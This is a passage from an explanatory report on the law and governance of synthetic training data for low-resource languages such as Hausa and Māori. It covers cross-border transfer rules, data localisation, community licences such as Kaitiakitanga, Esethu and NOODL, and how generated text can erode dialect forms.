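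Copying a website may not count as a transfer of data from Nigeria. The posts clearly leave the country if the forum's server is in Lagos and the developer's program runs in Germany, but if the server is in Ireland, they left when the nurse posted them. This makes little difference to the developer, because the rest of the Act applies to its processing in either case.

India takes the opposite approach and lets companies send data to any country unless the government imposes conditions or restrictions, as Bar and Bench explains in *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. The government can require organisations to store certain data locally, but only if it has designated them for closer supervision. Nigeria's Act doesn't require companies to keep all personal data in the country either, though the NDPC can restrict transfers of particular categories.

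The NDPC has enforced the transfer rules. In July 2025 it fined the television company MultiChoice 766 million naira (about US$500,000) for violations that included unlawful transfers of Nigerians' data. It had also imposed a US$32.8 million penalty on Meta over its advertising and other practices, and the two sides settled in October 2025. Both companies had large businesses in Nigeria, and the NDPC would find it harder to enforce the rules against a foreign developer with no office, customers or property there.

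### Generating the dialogues abroad

Nigerian law still applies after the posts leave Nigeria, and the country where the generator runs may add its own rules. An Indian company that processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client must keep the data secure, but it is exempt from most of India's data-protection Act, including the rules on consent and transfers. Once the Act is fully in force, an Indian contractor could therefore generate dialogues from the Kano posts with fewer duties than if the patients lived in India.

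China's privacy law covers processing in China even if the people in the data live elsewhere. Under the March 2024 rules, however, a Chinese company can receive foreign data such as the Kano posts and send it back without a security assessment or standard contract, as long as the company adds no personal information from China or data that the state classifies as important.

The United States, where many generators run, has no general federal privacy law. Its main health-privacy law covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not a company that copies a forum. A state's privacy law protects that state's residents, and California's excludes much information that is lawfully public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair conduct, and in 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos. A California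 law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information and whether they used synthetic data. The summary could help the nurse find out about the project, but the law doesn't give her a right to refuse.

The developer can't keep the original posts indefinitely. If no other law sets a limit, the NDPC requires companies to stop storing data within six months of achieving its purpose. If the purpose was to generate dialogues, the six months start when the dialogues are finished. To handle later withdrawals of consent, the developer could delete the text and keep only coded links between posts and dialogues, though those links may still be personal data.

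### Selling the dialogues in Nigeria

If the developer sells the dialogues to a hospital in Kano, Nigeria's Act doesn't apply to the sale as long as nobody in them is identifiable. If a dialogue still reveals a patient, the hospital also becomes responsible for that data and needs its own legal ground.

The maximum penalty is 2% of annual gross revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is 10 million naira for important companies operating in Nigeria and 2 million for others. For a start-up with no revenue and no Nigerian operations, the maximum is under US$2,000. The NDPC can also order a company to stop processing, compensate people and account for the profits it made from the violation. These powers could matter more than the fine, especially to a developer that wants to keep selling in Nigeria.

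The rules may change. In May 2026 Nigeria's National Assembly signalled that it would review the Act, partly because of AI, according to Global Law Experts, a legal directory.

### Can a developer export only synthetic text?

A developer could run the generator in Nigeria and send only the dialogues abroad. Transfer rules apply to personal data, so they would not apply to dialogues in which nobody is identifiable. The rules on collection would still apply, and the developer would need the patients' consent to put their diagnoses into a prompt.

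To keep the posts in Nigeria, the developer would have to run the generator on a computer there. If the developer uses a commercial model hosted in the United States, the posts leave the country in the prompts, before any synthetic text exists. Running an open model on a local server avoids this. But if the developer fine-tunes that model on the posts and then exports it, any details it memorised leave the country too.

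The dialogues must also be anonymous, and countries define this differently. Brazil treats data as anonymous if no one could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort. China's definition, as written, is stricter and requires that it be impossible to identify anyone or restore the original information. The same dialogues could therefore count as anonymous in Brazil but not in China, so a developer collecting in several countries should plan for the strictest test.

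The NDPC's directive mentions synthetic data, but the meaning is unclear. It says AI developers must take into account the right to be forgotten "and the possibility of using synthetic data or tokenisation", which "may not be amenable to this right". This could be a recommendation to use synthetic data as a safeguard when personal data is hard to erase, or a warning that people can't easily have synthetic data about them erased. The first reading is slightly more likely, because the same article explains that the "possibility" of a safeguard implies a duty to take reasonable measures. Neither reading exempts synthetic text from the transfer rules.

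Authorities elsewhere in Asia have given more practical advice. In July 2024, Singapore's privacy regulator published a proposed guide that advises organisations to measure the risk of re-identification and address any that remains. South Korea's authority published a guide in December 2024 that includes safety tests and a review before use. Both guides call for developers to check privacy for each dataset, which fits the evidence on leakage.

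Anonymising data doesn't always lift restrictions on transferring it. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited transfers of large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia and four other countries. Because its purpose is national security, the rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. It doesn't cover the Kano posts, but it might cover synthetic text based on American health records. A developer could argue that such text no longer contains data about real people, but anonymisation alone would not exempt it.

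### Does keeping data in the country help?

Supporters of localisation argue that a regulator can inspect a server in its own country and enforce an order against whoever runs it. Nigeria's difficulty in reaching a foreign start-up supports this argument. Local storage can also make it harder for foreign governments to demand the data. The economic argument is that if Hausa text has to stay in Nigeria, foreign companies may have to pay Nigerian data centres, engineers and language experts, instead of copying the text for free and selling Nigerians a chatbot trained on it.

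Critics argue that these rules mainly burden small local groups. A large technology company can build a local data centre and hire lawyers, but a university team in Kano may rent foreign computing power because it can't afford its own. It may work with colleagues abroad and share its datasets through an American website. Localisation could also split a language's data along national borders. If Nigeria and Niger each kept their Hausa data at home, researchers might be unable to combine two small collections into one useful dataset.

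Storing data locally doesn't make it safe. A badly protected server can leak as easily in Lagos as in Frankfurt, and keeping data in the country may make it easier for that country's government to obtain. This matters for speakers of minority languages who have reason to fear the state.

The case for localisation is strongest for large collections of identifiable health data, where a leak could hurt many people and a local regulator needs to be able to act. It is weak for a few hundred hours of folk tales recorded with consent. Some laws already allow for such differences: China's requirements increase with the number of people and the sensitivity of the data, and India can limit its local-storage requirements to organisations it supervises more closely. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) requires an impact assessment for cross-border transfers of any size, so a two-person Hausa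 project that sends data abroad would face the same paperwork as a multinational. The NDPC could exempt small, low-risk language datasets without weakening protection for patients' records.

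## Who may decide about the data of a language community?

Speakers of a language rarely have a legal right to decide together how others use recordings and texts in it, because privacy law gives rights to individuals. Some communities have tried to gain this control through licences or by keeping the data on their own servers. These measures work best against developers who have to ask for access, and much less well against anyone who already has a copy or who trains on text that a model generated from the data.

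### What individual rights leave out

Suppose an archive in Kano has recordings of traditional healers describing their remedies in Hausa. A developer transcribes them, removes everything that could identify a person and uses the transcripts as seeds for synthetic text. Data-protection law doesn't apply to that text, so nobody can use the law to object. Yet the healers may consider some remedies secret, and a company could make money from them without paying anyone. Recordings of a minority dialect also carry a political risk, because a developer could use them to train software that recognises the dialect's speakers. A hostile government could then use that software on people who were never recorded.

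Individual consent doesn't solve the problem, because one healer can agree to publish a remedy that many others regard as theirs. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes a similar difficulty with Māori genealogies. No single relative can speak for everyone in a family tree. These genealogies, which many Māori consider sacred, include ancestry and DNA data and knowledge that connects families to particular mountains, rivers, plants and animals.

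Protecting individuals can even weaken a community's position. A careful developer removes details that identify the speaker, the village and sometimes the dialect, but without these details nobody can tell whose knowledge the text contains. By contrast, Kukutai describes digital labels that communities attach to cultural material to record where it came from and how others should treat it. The labels have no legal force. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have used them on wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress.

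International law recognises collective claims, but only for some groups. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives these peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and it may not help Hausa speakers, who are a majority in much of northern Nigeria and don't usually describe themselves as Indigenous in this sense.

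Māori have a stronger legal argument than most language communities. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* argues that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi guarantees Māori rights to data about Māori. But Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy.

### The CARE and OCAP principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data should benefit the people it comes from, and those people should help govern it. Anyone who works with the data has to show how the work supports those people and put their rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The alliance wrote CARE to complement an earlier set of principles, FAIR, which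 encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but doesn't address who benefits.

First Nations in Canada developed the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) in 1998, during work on a national health survey. Under these principles, a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information. It controls research about itself from planning to publication, and it can see data about its members no matter who holds it. Possession means physical custody, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce.

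The main practical difference between CARE and OCAP is who holds the data. A German university could follow CARE while storing Hausa recordings in Berlin, as long as Hausa speakers had real authority over them. Under OCAP, the community or an organisation it trusts would normally hold the recordings. Neither set of principles is law, but a community can make them binding by writing them into a research agreement.

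Zaghouani thinks CARE also suits dialect communities, which have similar worries about outsiders taking and misrepresenting their language. Its principles of authority and benefit do seem to fit, but these communities often have no equivalent of a tribal council to exercise that authority.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five tribes. It started as a radio station in 1990 and spent decades recording native speakers. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) explains how this archive led to the broadcaster's work on AI. Te Hiku Media had digitised thousands of hours of audio but found transcribing it by hand too slow, so in 2018 it obtained public funding to teach computers Māori. The work produced a transcription tool, Kaituhi, and the first synthetic Māori voice.

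Te Hiku calls itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. It doesn't release the data openly, and it considers requests for access according to *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. It does this partly for cultural reasons and partly because many Indigenous people lack the money and computers to profit from open data, so open release would mainly help outsiders.

### Three licences compared

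Te Hiku Media has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga licence. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers its language-processing service and protects data, the models derived from it and the tools built on those models. According to Kukutai, everyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* forbids using the transcription tool Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings. In Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, recordings stay on the user's device unless the user shares them. If they do, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the shared recordings and may train its models on them.

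Esethu is simpler to apply. The South African company Lelapa AI and the transcription company Way With Words created it for ten hours of isiXhosa speech (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025, *The Esethu Framework*). Anyone may use the recordings for non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA, which requires users to credit the source and publish adapted versions under the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, unless they are African. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.

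The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) also requires credit and publication under the same terms, but its other terms depend on the user's country. Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* that users in Africa and in any country below the World Bank's high-income category get ordinary open terms. Everyone else must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing power or training. CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped create NOODL, adds that users in developing countries must keep the data within developing countries.

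| | Kaitiakitanga | Esethu | NOODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | People whose purpose fits Māori customs and values | Anyone for non-commercial work; others by agreement | Anyone who meets the terms for their country |
| Who pays | No standard fee; benefits should return to the data's source | Commercial users outside Africa | Users in high-income countries |
| Who decides | Te Hiku, or whoever uploaded the data | The two companies | The dataset's provider |
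| Trained models | Covered | Not mentioned; commercial training needs an agreement | Not clearly covered |
| Generated text | Users may not build Māori datasets with the tools | Covered if it counts as an adaptation | Covered if it counts as a modified version |

These details can lead to quite different results for the same user. Suppose someone released one Hausa dataset under Esethu and another under NOODL. A German university could use the Esethu dataset for non-commercial research for free, but would owe a benefit for using the NOODL one. A Chinese company selling a chatbot would pay under Esethu but not under NOODL, at least while the World Bank classifies China as below high-income, as it did when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. He criticises this exemption because China is home to some of the largest AI companies.

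Esethu's definition of "African" may also have a loophole, because read literally, it could exempt a foreign company's subsidiary that is registered and headquartered in Nairobi.

Only the Kaitiakitanga licences deal clearly with synthetic data. Someone who used Kaituhi to transcribe Māori radio and then trained a model on the transcripts would break the licence. Under Esethu and NOODL, whether the terms cover synthetic data probably depends on copyright law. A translation or close rewrite of a text is an adaptation, so the licence terms would apply to it, but a new sentence from a model trained on the text may not be an adaptation.

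### Open licences for the same languages

Common Voice, the Mozilla Foundation's collection of speech from volunteers, takes the opposite approach by using CC0, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone can train a model on the recordings, sell it and generate new speech with it, without paying or crediting anybody. Mozilla has since supported the development of NOODL, and it commissioned Tarkowski's report.

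*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, from more than 2,300 people. The dataset combines the same CC BY 4.0 licence as AfriVoices-KE, the Kenyan speech dataset, with a separate ethical statement against uses such as voice cloning. The statement addresses generated speech directly, which neither Esethu nor NOODL clearly does. But CC BY permits use for any purpose, so the statement is probably more a request than a condition a court would enforce. Privacy law might still protect a speaker whose voice someone cloned.

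Marivate and colleagues acknowledge this compromise, writing that standard open licences can undermine community ownership and describing NOODL and Esethu as more equitable. Their team included one of NOODL's designers, Chijioke Okorie, and a co-founder of Lelapa AI. Funding may help explain why they used neither licence. The Gates Foundation and Meta paid for the project, and Okorie told Tarkowski that funders of African datasets typically require open release.

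### Who speaks for the community?

Te Hiku has good grounds to decide about its own archive, because five tribes own the organisation, and elders and other native speakers met in 2013 to confirm its purpose. But people speak Māori throughout New Zealand, and these five tribes have no authority over other tribes.

Māori also disagree about the commercial use of their language. Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes about Māori data sovereignty, argues on his blog that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit" in the language's digital colonisation and commercialisation. He mentions people who coined technical terms but didn't share them, and an online dictionary that charges its users. He complains that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is threatened. His criticism is a good reason to ask what an organisation does with the control it claims, though it doesn't show that outsiders should have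 free access.

Esethu's claim to represent a community is weaker. Eight of the roughly 19 million people who speak isiXhosa as a first or second language recorded the dataset. The published clauses of the commercial agreement give these eight no vote on who gets a licence. The two companies decide, and one of them receives all the proceeds, which it must spend on new African-language data. The speakers may well approve, but the arrangement makes the companies trustees for a community that has no way to replace them.

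The only dataset released under NOODL so far involved more participation. It contains speech in Dholuo, which about five million people speak in Kenya. People who had helped create it attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves. Tarkowski notes that NOODL doesn't require such a process, though its designers hope for one.

No organisation could plausibly represent all Hausa speakers. Zaghouani suggests advisory boards for Arabic that include speakers from different countries, age groups, and urban and rural areas. A similar Hausa board could advise on a particular set of recordings. It would be more credible if it claimed authority only over those recordings, since the language also belongs to speakers who disagree with the board.

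A community's authority can conflict with an individual's wishes. A healer might want to share a remedy with the world that other healers want to keep secret. Collective control can also let powerful people silence others, for example if elders block recordings in which young women describe mistreatment. A project could require both the speaker and the community to agree before it releases a recording. This protects secrets well but still lets a majority suppress a speaker's own story, so the community's veto should cover only knowledge that is shared.

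### Developers who never agreed

A licence can bind a developer through contract or through copyright. A contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright also binds a developer who scrapes a text or buys it second-hand. But copyright protects only the particular wording or recording, not the language, the facts or the ideas. It also has exceptions, such as the EU rule that research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, even if a contract forbids it.

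Suppose a group of Kano nurses writes 1,000 Hausa dialogues and releases them under NOODL. A company copies them and sells them to a German developer without mentioning the licence. If the nurses own the copyright, they could still sue, but they would have to discover the sale, prove the copying and pay for a case abroad. Planting several copies of a canary in the dialogues might help them prove the copying.

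Suppose the company uses the dialogues to generate a million new ones and sells only those. If no passage resembles the originals, the nurses probably have no copyright claim against the buyer. Synthetic data therefore offers a way around all three licences. A contract can forbid the first company to generate text, but it doesn't bind anyone who later downloads the results.

The best-known dispute concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori among 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku criticised the project in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). In *8th February 2023*, Willison (2023) quotes a passage questioning who gave developers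 the right to create "a derived work" from Indigenous data and then make it freely available.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed retraining and re-releasing Whisper without the Māori audio. This would remove 0.2% of the training data but wouldn't affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded. Te Hiku's refusal to publish its own archive therefore looks sensible, since developers can't scrape recordings that were never online. However, much of Te Hiku's broadcasting has to be public to serve its audience.

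### Do restrictions leave a language worse served?

Critics of restrictive licences can point to real losses. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but couldn't release them because it found no licence that would benefit their creators. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* acknowledges that fear of exploitation can lead people to withhold knowledge even from their own community, so that nobody passes it on. Asking for permission also takes time. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku Media warns that its small team can't answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous ones.

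More training data clearly improves speech recognition. When Marivate and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on isiXhosa for one pass through the data, it got 39.6% of words wrong with 50 hours of recordings and 24.2% with 250 hours. The Esethu dataset has only ten hours. Training on it lowered another model's error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, in a test with only two speakers.

Licences with different terms can also make small datasets hard to combine. Esethu's non-commercial terms and NOODL each require adapted versions to stay under the original licence. A researcher who merged two Hausa collections, one under each licence, probably could not publish the result without permission from both providers.

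But open licensing doesn't guarantee more data. Common Voice has the most permissive terms, but the version that Marivate and colleagues list had nine hours of speech from 28 people across six South African languages. Swivuriso has hundreds of times as much because funders paid for it. And an organisation that keeps its archive closed has produced a transcription tool, a synthetic voice and a pronunciation app for Māori. Public funding made this work possible, and a Hausa project with less money might depend more on outside developers.

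Tarkowski gives supporters of restrictions a second reply, arguing that large companies can turn open data into products long before local developers can, and then take the market. On this view, a language may get a chatbot sooner under an open licence but lose the local companies that would have maintained it. This is plausible, but he offers no case in which NOODL has changed the outcome. Marivate, who supports community control, accepts that building trust slows data collection.

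### What speakers have received

There is little evidence so far that licence fees benefit speakers. Rajab and colleagues paid the eight isiXhosa speakers for recording, but their account of licence income is a forecast. It starts with monthly income equal to 1% of the cost of creating the dataset, growing by 20% each quarter, and projects that reinvesting this income could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year. The stated income can't pay for that. Over 12 months it would come to

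3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost, which at the same cost per hour would buy fewer than two more hours.

Free alternatives make the forecast even less likely, because a community can't charge for access if its funders pay for an open collection in the same language. Swivuriso offers 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 speakers under an open licence, so a foreign company has little reason to pay for ten hours. Way With Words and people connected with Lelapa AI worked on both datasets. NOODL has the same problem, because the openly licensed Kenyan dataset also includes Dholuo.

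Tarkowski gives no example so far of a user providing a benefit under NOODL, and he considers its benefit-sharing rules underdeveloped. The best-documented payments to speakers have been for making recordings, whatever the licence. The Kenyan project paid about US$16 an hour, or roughly US$48,000 in total if it paid that rate for all 3,000 hours. These payments are certain and immediate, but they stop when the recording ends, even if a company later earns millions from the data.

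Communities have benefited more clearly from controlling their data than from fees. Te Hiku decides who uses its archive and has built tools for its own listeners. Kukutai describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Māori tribes used a data platform set up for tribal leaders to see vaccination rates by neighbourhood and decide where to send their vaccination teams. These communities benefited because they had the data and people who could work with it, not because they received a share of somebody else's profits.

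### When generated text replaces speech

Synthetic data weakens a community's bargaining position because a developer who can generate speech cheaply has less reason to pay speakers or accept their terms. It can also displace dialect forms, and Zaghouani's 2026 guidelines for dialect resources are mainly meant to prevent this displacement.

He recommends storing generated text separately from human text and labelling each item with the model, date and prompt that produced it. Prompts should name the dialect and give its typical forms. For Tunisian Arabic, for example, a developer could specify the future marker *besh* so that the model doesn't use the standard *sawfa*. Native speakers should review the output before release, and developers should check whether dialect forms become rarer from one release to the next. For large projects, he suggests limiting generated text to a set share of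 the dataset, such as 20%.

Labels matter as much as the limit. Suppose 10% of the sentences in a Hausa collection contain forms typical of Sokoto, and a generator never produces them. If a developer adds generated text until it makes up a fifth of the collection, the share falls to 8%. If the next developer can't tell which sentences are generated, treats them all as human and again adds a fifth, it falls to 6.4%. After five rounds it is

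10% × 0.8^5 ≈ 3.3%,

even though every developer kept to the limit.

The guidelines are based on linguistic research and on studies of models trained on their own output, not on experiments with dialect collections. Nobody has shown that 20% is the right limit, and some generators may preserve Sokoto forms better than this example assumes. Keeping the original recordings is an easy precaution in any case, because a community can use them to restore forms that a generator dropped. If it has only a mixed, unlabelled collection, it may not be able to tell which sentences its speakers produced.
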